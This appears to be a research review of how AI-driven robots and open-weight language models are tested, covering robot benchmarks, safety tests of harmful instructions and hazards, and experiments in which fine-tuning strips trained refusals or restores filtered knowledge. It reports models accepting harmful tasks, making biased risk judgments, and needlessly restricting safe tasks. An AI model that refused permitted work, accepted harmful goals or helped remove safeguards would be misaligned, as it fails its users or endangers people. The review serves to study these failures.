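Physical Intelligence collected training data for π0.5 in about 100 homes, then had the robot clean homes it had never seen. Kadam and Parsa note that data from other robots and places was important for success in the new homes. Data from the web mainly helped with unfamiliar objects, and its effect on overall success was too small to distinguish from chance.

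Simulators allow far more attempts, because a program can reset the scene instantly. The most popular test, LIBERO, uses a simulated arm to move objects around. Several models score 97% or 98% on it, including some that never trained on large collections of robot data. LIBERO therefore no longer shows which model is best, and two modified versions suggest that the high scores partly reflect memorisation:

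- In LIBERO-PRO, OpenVLA and π0 fell from above 90% to 0% when the researchers moved the objects slightly. On one set of tasks, π0.5 still managed 38%.
- In LIBERO-Plus, a different camera angle or starting position for the robot cut success from about 95% to below 30%. Many models largely ignored the instruction.

Some newer models cope better with changed conditions. NEO-VLA scored 95.3% on LIBERO and 89.7% on LIBERO-Plus. In another test, its developers trained it in tidy simulated scenes, then changed things such as the clutter and lighting. Its success rate was 69.4%, compared with 10.7% for a version fine-tuned on robot data alone, which had lost much of its ability to understand language. The developers avoided this loss in NEO-VLA by mixing general picture and text data into the training.

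Long tasks are also a weakness. On CALVIN, a simulated test in which a robot must complete five steps in a row, Song and colleagues report that LLaVA-VLA completed the first step in 96.2% of runs and all five in 50.6%. If every step had a 96.2% chance of success, about 82% of runs would have completed all five. Perhaps each step leaves the objects in a slightly unusual position that makes the next step harder.

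Rankings also change from one simulator to another. VLA-Adapter is among the models with near-perfect scores on LIBERO, but Takagi and colleagues measured less than 1% for it on Meta-World, where SmolVLA scored 57% and π0.5 44%. A model that does so well on LIBERO can probably control an arm to some degree, so the difference between its two scores may come mostly from how each team trained it.

A simulator can still predict physical results if its makers match it closely to a particular robot. Kadam and Parsa cite SimplerEnv, which copies two real robot set-ups, including how the robots respond to commands. Its results correlated strongly with those of the physical robots. This supports using SimplerEnv to test those robots on similar tasks, but not to predict how a robot would perform in a crowded home.

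### Months of use in other people's homes

A home robot would need to be far more reliable than these trials can show. A robot that does 20 jobs a day and succeeds 95% of the time fails about once a day. Some failures only waste time, while others break a glass or hurt someone. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure.

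Most trials use a few objects on a table, with a researcher nearby to stop the robot. Even 3,000 attempts in a laboratory would miss much of what happens over several months in a home. Cameras get dirty, joints wear and owners rearrange their furniture. Children and pets get in the way, and people give vague instructions or change their minds.

Automatic testing could help reveal wear and rare faults. AutoEval, which Kadam and Parsa describe, detects whether a robot has succeeded and resets the scene by itself, so a test can run day and night. Its scores closely match those from trials run by people. But it tests the same scenes each time, so it can't replace trials in different homes.

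Independent tests are also rare. Developers usually choose the tasks, train the rival models and decide what counts as success. RoboArena reduces this problem by having evaluators at seven institutions compare models on the same type of robot without knowing which model they are watching. They have made more than 600 comparisons. The resulting rankings are more accurate than those from tests at a single laboratory, but they don't measure how often the top-ranked model would fail in a buyer's kitchen.

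## Safety tests of robots run by AI models

A robot run by an AI model can cause harm in three main ways. It can accept a harmful instruction, such as taking away someone's wheelchair. It can misjudge a physical hazard, for example by handing a hot drink to a small child. Or it can carry out a harmless instruction badly, for example by driving off the top of the stairs during a delivery. In tests from late 2026, the best hosted models rarely accepted plainly harmful instructions, but they often chose the wrong response to a hazard. Several small open-weight models did badly both at refusing harmful instructions and at responding to hazards.

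### Why a written refusal may not stop a robot

When a chatbot refuses to write something harmful, the text never exists. But a robot moves when a program sends commands to its motors, so a refusal prevents a harmful movement only if it stops the program from sending those commands.

In Google's split design, a reasoning model receives the instruction and calls a vision-language-action model to carry it out. If the reasoning model declines to call it, the robot arm doesn't move. But anyone who controls the software can send the instruction straight to the vision-language-action model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model that outputs only numbers for movements. Such a model can't write a refusal, though the company points out that it can't produce harmful text either.

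If the model refuses after the robot has already received a chunk of movements, the refusal doesn't cancel the remaining movements unless the control program discards them.

Google DeepMind recommends adding a reasoning model to evaluate instructions, low-level controllers to avoid collisions, and hardware safety mechanisms. Someone who runs an open-weight robot model at home can leave out the reasoning model, which is the only part that could refuse an instruction.

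### Harmful instructions

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues tested four chatbots available in December 2023. The study appeared in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* in 2025. The researchers told each chatbot that it controlled a robot with arms, could speak to people and would receive accurate text descriptions of what the robot saw. They then listed 31 harmful tasks, including theft, blackmail and poisoning, along with ordinary chores such as making coffee.

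The chatbots rated each task on a five-point scale from "feasible and easy" to "conceptually impossible". In a second version of the prompt, they also had to say whether the task was acceptable. Four of the harmful tasks, such as picking out criminals by their appearance, were impossible to do properly.

| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible | Impossible tasks rated feasible, both versions |
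|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2, an open-weight model) | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 | 6 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 | 2 |

All four models accepted one harmful task, moving people's mobility aids away without permission. ChatGPT and HuggingChat also accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

The ratings of acceptability are the most informative. A robot that can talk could blackmail someone, so a chatbot that rates blackmail as feasible may be correct, and Azeem and colleagues did not ask in the first version of the prompt whether the robot should do it. They count the answer as a failure because they think a safe system should treat harmful tasks as outside its abilities. When they also asked about acceptability, the chatbots blocked more of the harmful tasks.

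The researchers ran each version once per chatbot and judged a system unsafe if it failed even once. A single run can be enough to show that a system is unsafe, but it is too little to rank the chatbots reliably. The rule also doesn't measure usefulness, so a robot that refused every chore would pass. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University, reports that the team wants independent safety certification similar to that in aviation and medicine.

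A separate part of the study tested discrimination in GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, an open-weight model that the researchers ran on their own computer. The models completed sentences such as "I judge the risk level of [a person] to be" with "low", "medium" or "high". The method assumes that the robot acts on the likeliest completion:

chosen action = the option with the highest probability, given the prompt

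The researchers changed only the description of the person. Mistral put the probability of "high" risk at 70% or more for people described as Palestinian, Muslim or Middle Eastern. GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind people as partners in factory work. When choosing whom to ask to cook dinner, it almost always preferred a non-disabled person to a disabled one, whatever the disability. These instructions were harmless, and the harm came from how the robot would have treated people. The researchers deliberately supplied the personal details, so a real robot would behave this way only if such details entered its prompt from its designers or its conversations.

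Researchers have also got commercial robots to accept instructions their models should have refused, as Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) note in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*.

### Whether newer models refuse more often

Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, tested 16 models in November 2026. Each model received an instruction and either one picture or a series of two to eight pictures of a robot at work. It had to choose whether to proceed, proceed with precautions, ask a question or refuse. When shown a series, it could also choose to try to recover from a failure or call a person.

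The table gives results for single pictures first, then for series of pictures. A decision counts as fully correct only if the model chooses the right response, identifies any hazard and proposes a workable next step.

| Model | Harmful goals accepted | Safe tasks needlessly restricted | Fully correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (hosted) | 0% / 0% | 49% / 42% | 56% / 62% |
| GPT-6 Astra (hosted) | 0.4% / 1.3% | 42% / 26% | 56% / 57% |
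| Gemini 3.8 Flash (hosted) | 0% / 2.5% | 47% / 32% | 52% / 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (hosted, 2025) | 0% / 2.5% | 75% / 53% | 41% / 37% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (open-weight) | 0% / 5% | 83% / 23% | 24% / 27% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (open-weight) | 18% / 14% | 2% / 47% | 37% / 13% |
| Qwen3.5-2B (open-weight) | 17% / 79% | 22% / 11% | 21% / 8% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B (open-weight, made for robots) | 25% / 84% | 26% / 2% | 20% / 10% |

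The hosted models almost never accepted a harmful goal. Size seems to matter more than whether the weights are open, because the largest Qwen model did nearly as well as the hosted ones. But that model also put needless restrictions on 83% of the safe single-picture tasks, so its good record partly reflects general caution. The acceptance figures may also be too low, because they exclude any model that agreed to a harmful goal "with precautions" instead of outright.

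An earlier test, SafeAgentBench, gave much worse results. The most cautious of its eight agents rejected only 10% of openly hazardous tasks, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). Newer models probably explain part of the difference. The answer options may also matter, since EmbodiSafety lists refusal as one of them. Azeem and colleagues similarly saw better results when they asked whether tasks were acceptable.

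Small models can learn to refuse harmful goals. After Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on 40,000 examples, it went from accepting 79% of harmful goals in series of pictures to accepting none. But it also needlessly restricted 72% of safe tasks in such series, up from 11%. An owner might find a robot running the retrained model too annoying and go back to the original.

### Physical hazards

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether models recognise situations in which someone could get hurt. Sermanet and colleagues built the first version from hospital injury reports and ordinary pictures from robots' cameras. An image generator added hazards to the pictures, such as a chainsaw on a table, and the tested model had to classify whether an instruction was undesirable in that setting. The best result, 84.3% agreement with people, came from giving the model a list of rules that another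 model had generated from the data.

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, made a harder version with three parts:

- **Text.** In one of 319 scenarios, a three-year-old has a pill from a grandmother's pill case in their mouth. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likeliest type of injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging what effect an action would have, where top models scored 74%.
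- **Video.** The 287 clips show a safe scene turning dangerous. Accuracy was 27% lower than for text with Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower with GPT-5. Asked for the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of people's answers in 56% of clips.
- **Physical limits.** Models learned, for example, that their robot could not lift more than 20 kilograms, and then pointed to the objects it could safely handle. They broke such limits in 38.6% to 75% of 164 pictures.

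Smaller models generally did worse, which matters for robots that run their models locally. GPT-5 mini was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at identifying the type of injury. Giving models more time to reason improved their answers, but a robot about to bump into someone has to react quickly.

ASIMOV has no separate human score because people's answers define the correct ones. EmbodiSafety allows a rough comparison between people and models. Three experts labelled a sample without seeing the reference answers, and their majority vote was correct for 94% of single pictures and 92% of picture series. The best models scored about 73% on the full sets.

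Newer models usually do better, but not always. Gemini 3.8 Flash made more fully correct decisions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on series of pictures GPT-5.5 scored 61% and the newer GPT-6 Astra 57%. Even when GPT-6 Astra rightly chose to take precautions in a series and identified the hazard, its plan for handling the hazard was inadequate 27% of the time.

In many of these errors, the model is too cautious, which wastes time but rarely hurts anyone. The more dangerous error is to go ahead when the robot should have refused, asked, taken precautions or called a person. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 4.6% of the single-picture cases.

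Google has since added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests the reasoning model's control over the rest of the robot. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities: refusing tasks that break operating limits, triggering a protective stop, keeping the vision-language-action model from attempting tasks it can't do, and asking people for help. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 beat its predecessor and other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. The model also stopped a humanoid when someone came close and resumed work once the area was clear.

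### Harmless instructions carried out badly

For *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the company Andon Labs connected language models to a small wheeled robot and asked them to help deliver butter in an office. The models could drive and turn the robot, take photos, read a map and exchange messages with people. Each model tried each task five times. Three people did the same tasks by remote control, with the same tools and without knowing the office's layout.

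| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which bag holds butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until someone confirms taking the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
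| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

Llama 4 Maverick, the only open-weight model in the test, averaged 7%. Gemini and Claude differed by only one success, with five attempts per task, so the gap between them means little. The gap between the models and people is much too large to be luck. The models date from 2025, and the stronger models of 2026 might do considerably better.

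Most failures only delayed the delivery of the butter, but some could have damaged the robot or hurt someone below it. A model drove the robot down stairs until the researchers told it that the robot had wheels. Even then, a model that moved closer to some stairs to photograph them and warn people controlled the robot so poorly that it went over the edge.

In another trial, Claude Opus 4.1 sent a photo of a laptop screen that showed a confidential document. Sharrock and colleagues thought the model might not have understood what the document was. If so, this was a failure of perception, and training the model to refuse more often might not have prevented it.

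### From a wrong decision to an injury

Azeem and colleagues used text, while ASIMOV and EmbodiSafety mostly use text and computer-generated scenes. This lets researchers test dangerous situations without endangering anyone, but it measures decisions, and an injury requires several more things to go wrong:

expected injuries = dangerous situations × chance of a wrong decision × chance that the robot carries it out × chance that nothing stops it × chance that someone is hurt

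A benchmark score can't be read as an injury rate, because a robot may not carry out a wrong decision, and other safeguards may stop the movement if it does. In an invented example, a robot meets 1,000 dangerous situations, decides wrongly in 5% of them and carries out half of those decisions, which results in 25 dangerous movements. If other safeguards catch 99% of such movements, one gets through in every 4,000 situations.

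The scenes may also be easier to judge than real ones, because the researchers left out some kinds of cases that a home robot has to deal with. Cui and colleagues removed pictures in which motion blur or other objects hid something important, and Jindal and colleagues removed scenarios on which their human raters disagreed.

### Safeguards that do not depend on the model

Engineers protected people from robots long before language models controlled any. *From bits to atoms* (2026) describes how they analysed hazards and added backup systems for industrial robots, then limited force and pressure and added safety-rated stops for robots that work beside people.

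Speed limits are effective because the energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed:

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

A 10-kilogram arm moving at one metre per second has 5 joules of kinetic energy, and at half that speed it has 1.25. A slower arm also travels less distance before the robot reacts. If a robot acts on a picture that is 1.4 seconds old, its hand can move 1.4 metres at the higher speed before the robot responds to someone who has just stepped into its path.

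A force limit makes a robot arm stop or give way when it pushes too hard. Jindal and colleagues cite ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that gives early guidance on such limits. A separate safety controller can enforce them with its own sensors, whatever the AI model commands. An emergency stop lets a person halt the motors directly, but it works only if someone reaches it in time, and cutting the power can be dangerous if it makes a humanoid fall over or an arm drop its load.

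Other safeguards are programs that check the model's output. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes several, including RoboGuard, which checks plans against rules for the situation, and CORE, which filters movement commands to keep the robot out of unsafe areas. In *Physical Agentic AI* (2026), a simulated rover had to stay within a fixed area 16 metres wide, and the software rejected any destination outside it before the rover moved.

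A stop that the AI model has to trigger fails if the model doesn't notice the person, so it is not independent in this sense. Google DeepMind says in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that its models' ability to stop for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells customers not to use the model for safety-critical work in areas such as healthcare or transport. *ARC* (2026) argues that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour but doesn't certify a complete robot or settle what it may do at a particular site.

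### What an owner can change

How much an owner can change a robot's limits depends on how the robot is built. Someone who builds an arm from hobby parts sets every limit, but some limits on an industrial robot may be locked.

| Safeguard | Can the owner alter it? |
|---|---|
| Refusals and safety rules in the prompt | Yes, if the owner runs the software |
| Programs that check plans or commands | Yes, if they run on the owner's computer |
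| Limits on the working area, speed or force | Often, if they are ordinary settings; harder if the maker has locked them in the motor controller |
| Separate safety controller | Sometimes, but usually only with technical skill or access to the hardware |
| Emergency stop | The owner can disable it with physical access, though nobody can do so just by changing the AI model |
| Weak motors and a light body | Only by replacing parts |

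Downloading a different model therefore removes none of the safeguards in the lower half of the table. These safeguards protect best against accidental collisions, where the robot moves too fast or pushes too hard, and much less against a person who wants to cause harm. A force limit set for a bare gripper may not prevent a serious cut if the gripper holds a knife. A slow, gentle robot could still photograph a shower room or move a wheelchair out of its user's reach.

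## Experiments on the safeguards of open-weight models

A robot's motors and controllers can limit what it does, but a downloaded language model has only the safeguards its developer built into the weights. Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning can remove those refusals quickly and cheaply. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data or train a model to resist tampering. Before release, they can alter a copy to find out how dangerous it could become. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, leaving out dangerous material usually gave the most lasting protection, though researchers disagree about how lasting it is.

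### How well trained refusals survive

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, sizes that recent phones can run. For each model and each kind of tampering, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. An automatic grader scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

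Every model reached a worst-case score above 0.74. The researchers counted only altered models that kept at least 90% of their original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This limit excludes models that agree to everything after tampering but are too damaged to be useful. Tampering of this kind lowered one model's score on the general test from 59% to 18%.

People can also weaken refusals by accident. Fine-tuning on harmless material, as a company might do to adapt a model to its own documents, made the models more likely to answer harmful requests. Users who lack the skill to alter a model can download altered copies that other people share online.

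### Training a model to resist tampering

Refusals are probably easy to remove because safety training changes a model's behaviour more than its knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's existing abilities in place and makes only shallow changes, which more fine-tuning can undo.

Some developers therefore train models to resist tampering. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes text on a forbidden subject and is meant to leave other activity unchanged. Other methods simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights to make such fine-tuning less effective.

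Hossain and colleagues applied seven such methods to three models each. None withstood full-strength tampering while preserving the model's abilities. The method that showed some promise cut the average harmfulness score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two methods badly damaged the general knowledge of the Llama models, which still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness after tampering.

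These methods work better against weak attempts. When the researchers limited the harmful training and tuned one defence against it, the score on one model fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might stop accidental damage or a half-hearted attempt, but a determined person can train for longer.

Developers' claims about their defences also need checking. Papers that propose a defence often report that it survives thousands of fine-tuning steps, each a small update to the weights. According to Hossain and colleagues, outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most.

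### Leaving dangerous material out

One way to stop a model from revealing dangerous facts is to prevent it from learning them. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Once compressed, a model of that size could fit on a phone.

They wanted to remove text about biology that could help someone create a biological threat. Their filter had two stages:

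1. A program searched every training document for terms taken from about 24,500 documents on such subjects. It flagged any document with at least two of them.
2. A small AI model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, checked the flagged documents and decided which to remove.

The stricter version skipped the filter's second stage and removed every document the program flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main training data and 9.4% in the data for a shorter final training phase. A milder version used the second stage in the final phase and removed 5% of that phase's documents. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

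To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of fairly harmless multiple-choice questions about threat-related biology. A model can get 46% of the original questions right by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side.

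The filtered models knew much less about the removed subjects and did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. The researchers then trained the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods. Further training on harmless text didn't bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid circuit breaking.

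The filter fails when someone supplies the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made this harder, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

This weakness matters for a phone assistant that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model may add little. Their argument is convincing when one abstract contains the answer, but less so when the model can combine many papers or explain them to someone who couldn't follow them alone.

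Filtering also seems to work on precise scientific knowledge that appears in relatively few documents, but poorly on general behaviour, such as writing abuse or complying with harmful requests, because that behaviour requires no specialised knowledge. Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open question, since attackers and defenders need many of the same skills.

### How much resistance filtering adds

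Even 10,000 training steps is not a large obstacle. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might take more expertise to assemble.

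*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the missing knowledge caused the resistance at all. A model's weights can be rewritten so that it gives identical answers but learns at a different speed. The researchers rewrote the *Deep Ignorance* models in this way, trained them on some of the WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps and tested them on others. The table shows average accuracy over three runs.

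| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rewriting the filtered model removed its disadvantage on the training questions and more than half of its disadvantage on new ones. The remaining six-point gap could be due to chance, because results varied by several points between runs. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance to tampering.

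That conclusion goes further than their experiment supports. Their runs were much shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study, and they trained the models on exam questions instead of scientific papers, which may teach exam technique as well as biology. But the runs do show that a model that withstands a given number of training steps in one test may fail sooner if an attacker prepares the weights differently.

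Two other teams used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams and lost little in other subjects, apart from a slight drop in biology.

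Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made it easier to teach a model what to refuse. After the same refusal training, a model with the medical tokens removed refused new medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing many more ordinary requests. By contrast, the model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

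Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined document filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how much medical text a model with about one billion parameters needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model:

| Protection | Medical text needed |
|---|---|
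| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then suppressing medical knowledge after training | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents and suppressing medical knowledge during training | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression during training therefore multiplied the amount of text needed by about 20. The factor was only three for the smallest model, which has 113 million parameters, so the method may work even better on larger models. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text originally used to train the billion-parameter model.

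Document filtering was undone here with 100,000 tokens, while 305 million had not fully undone it in *Deep Ignorance*. Much of the difference probably comes from how recovery was measured. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens only until the model could predict medical text well, and a model may learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learns the facts needed to answer difficult questions.

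### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI altered a copy to see how dangerous it could become. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who could spend at least $1 million on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

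The researchers then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. On a set of long questions about biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the experts' score of 20%. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

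On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered model beat o3, one of the company's hosted models, by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, the two models did about equally well on average. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss.

Training the model to hack made little difference. The altered model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. Neither it nor o3 could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

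OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the altered model did not reach the company's "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known threats. The company then released the weights.

A test like this protects the public only if a bad result would stop or delay the release, because it adds nothing to the model that would hinder an attacker later. It can also underestimate the danger, since attackers may have better data or tools than the testers. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data sets were fairly small and their tools simple.

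Comparing each new model with existing ones can also let the total danger grow, because every release can pass if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend judging absolute risk as well as added risk.

OpenAI had also filtered some hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the data from several biology sources. The halving seemed to have little effect, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model trained without that reduction, though the two models may have differed in other ways. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, where the strict filter removed every flagged document instead of about half of the data. Casper and colleagues reasonably conclude that the effect of filtering depends on how a developer does it.

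### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot reported the effects of removing hacking material from the training of a very strong open-weight model. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model had become better at hacking as its training expanded, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it to attack systems. The company removed security-related material from two later stages of training but kept general programming tasks.

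Moonshot tested the model on recently disclosed faults in real software, such as the Linux operating system. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the software run code chosen by the model. The released version succeeded on 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the security material and 33% for the previous model, Kimi K3, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

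Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.5 percentage points over its predecessor. The removal took away 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from general programming skill, which developers want to keep. But the removal also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, so a harder test might show a bigger effect.

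Moonshot argues that the release doesn't advance what AI can do in hacking, because closed models that had been public for at least three months were still better. It also says open models help defenders check old software. Maier takes these arguments seriously but notes that Moonshot based the comparison on its own private test. Outsiders can now test the released weights, but to check the 9.5-point difference they would also need the version with the security material. The figures don't show how quickly further training would restore the lost skill.

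Kimi K3's refusals offered little protection when UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested its hacking ability in July. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Its limited skill was a bigger obstacle. In 41 tasks involving faults in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run code of its choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average.

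### Small and compressed models

Models on phones are usually small, and small models may refuse less often even before anyone alters them. In the robot tests described earlier, the smallest Qwen3.5 model accepted most of the harmful goals in picture series, while the largest accepted few.

Model size matters less after tampering. Hossain and colleagues found worst-case scores of 0.86 to 0.90 for models with seven or eight billion parameters and no added defences, and 0.85 for one with four billion. In early tests with larger models, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93 after tampering, compared with 0.83 for its eight-billion-parameter relative. The larger model may simply have given better answers, since the grader gives higher scores to specific and convincing ones.

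Some small models looked more resistant to tampering partly because it damaged their general ability more. When the researchers accepted a 20% loss of general ability instead of 10%, the harmfulness scores of two small Qwen models rose sharply.

Most models that run on phones are also quantized, and Hossain and colleagues did not include quantization among their nine kinds of tampering. Quantization slightly changes nearly every weight, so it could plausibly weaken refusals unintentionally. A good average test score wouldn't rule this out, because compression can harm some abilities more than others. It hurt Bonsai 27B's instruction following much more than its mathematics, and refusal is also a learned response to an instruction.

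Even if compression made a model refuse fewer harmful requests, the model might not become more dangerous, because its answers to those requests may also get worse. A developer could test this by giving the model the same requests before and after compression, then grading the refusals and the answers separately. The results would matter most for people who use a phone model without modifying it, including children, since a determined attacker can remove the refusals anyway.

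### From test scores to real help

None of these experiments measures uplift, the difference a model makes to what a real person can do. To measure it, researchers could randomly divide volunteers into two groups, let only one of them use the model, and give both the same task:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Suppose 30% of people succeed with the model and 25% with only a search engine. The uplift is five percentage points, even if the model scores 90% on an exam about the subject.

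O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with exam questions, and the two studies of medicine also measured how well models predict text. Hossain and colleagues measured whether a harmful answer is specific and convincing, but such an answer can still be wrong. OpenAI compared its altered model with experts, but a model can beat an expert on a written test and still be of little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

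Hacking scores may be a better guide to real harm, because the model can carry out much of the attack itself. But a real attacker may not have a hint or the source code, and usually has to avoid detection. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of their professional-level hacking challenges. Someone searching published source code for faults could make that many attempts in private, but that many on a live system would probably attract attention.

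## Recorded misuse of locally run models

A locally run model leaves no log with a provider, so misuse is discovered only when police seize a device, offenders share what they made, or a security company finds malware containing instructions for a particular model. Model-sharing sites also show which altered models people offer, but not how anyone uses them. The best-documented misuse by far is the creation of AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Few published cases of hacking, fraud or propaganda identify the model, and fewer show where it ran.

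### Why the record is incomplete

A case enters the record only if someone notices the misuse and can then tell which model was behind it:

recorded cases = acts of misuse × chance that one comes to light × chance that investigators identify the model

If criminals misused local models 10,000 times, 5% of these acts came to light, and investigators identified the model in a fifth of those, the record would hold 100 cases. If investigators learned to identify the model twice as often, the record would double even though the amount of misuse hadn't changed.

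The chance of tracing misuse to a locally run model varies a lot between crimes. Offenders trade abuse imagery, and the files sometimes contain metadata identifying the software used to make them. A scam letter usually contains no sign of whether a model wrote it, let alone which one.

Misuse of hosted models is easier to count than misuse of local ones, because a provider can search its own logs. A longer list of hosted cases therefore doesn't show that hosted models do more harm. Sokhansanj acknowledges that direct evidence on local models is limited, so researchers have to extrapolate from what they know about AI in general.

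### Child sexual abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK organisation, searches for child sexual abuse imagery online and works to get it removed. According to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026), its analysts assessed 6,310 AI-made images as illegal in those six months, 40% more than in the whole of 2025. The longer record is less regular. The figures for earlier still images in this table follow from the totals in IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*:

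| Period | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | about 4,600 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | Not given |

The number of still images fell by about a third in 2025, so the latest figure looks larger compared with 2025 than with 2024. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the 2026 total will be nearly twice the 2024 total.

IWF cautions that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The 8,029 images and videos in its 2025 total came from 491 reports, an average of about 16 each, so a few large finds could noticeably change a year's total. Analysts may also miss realistic AI images, because they record an image as AI-made only when its source or its data shows that it is.

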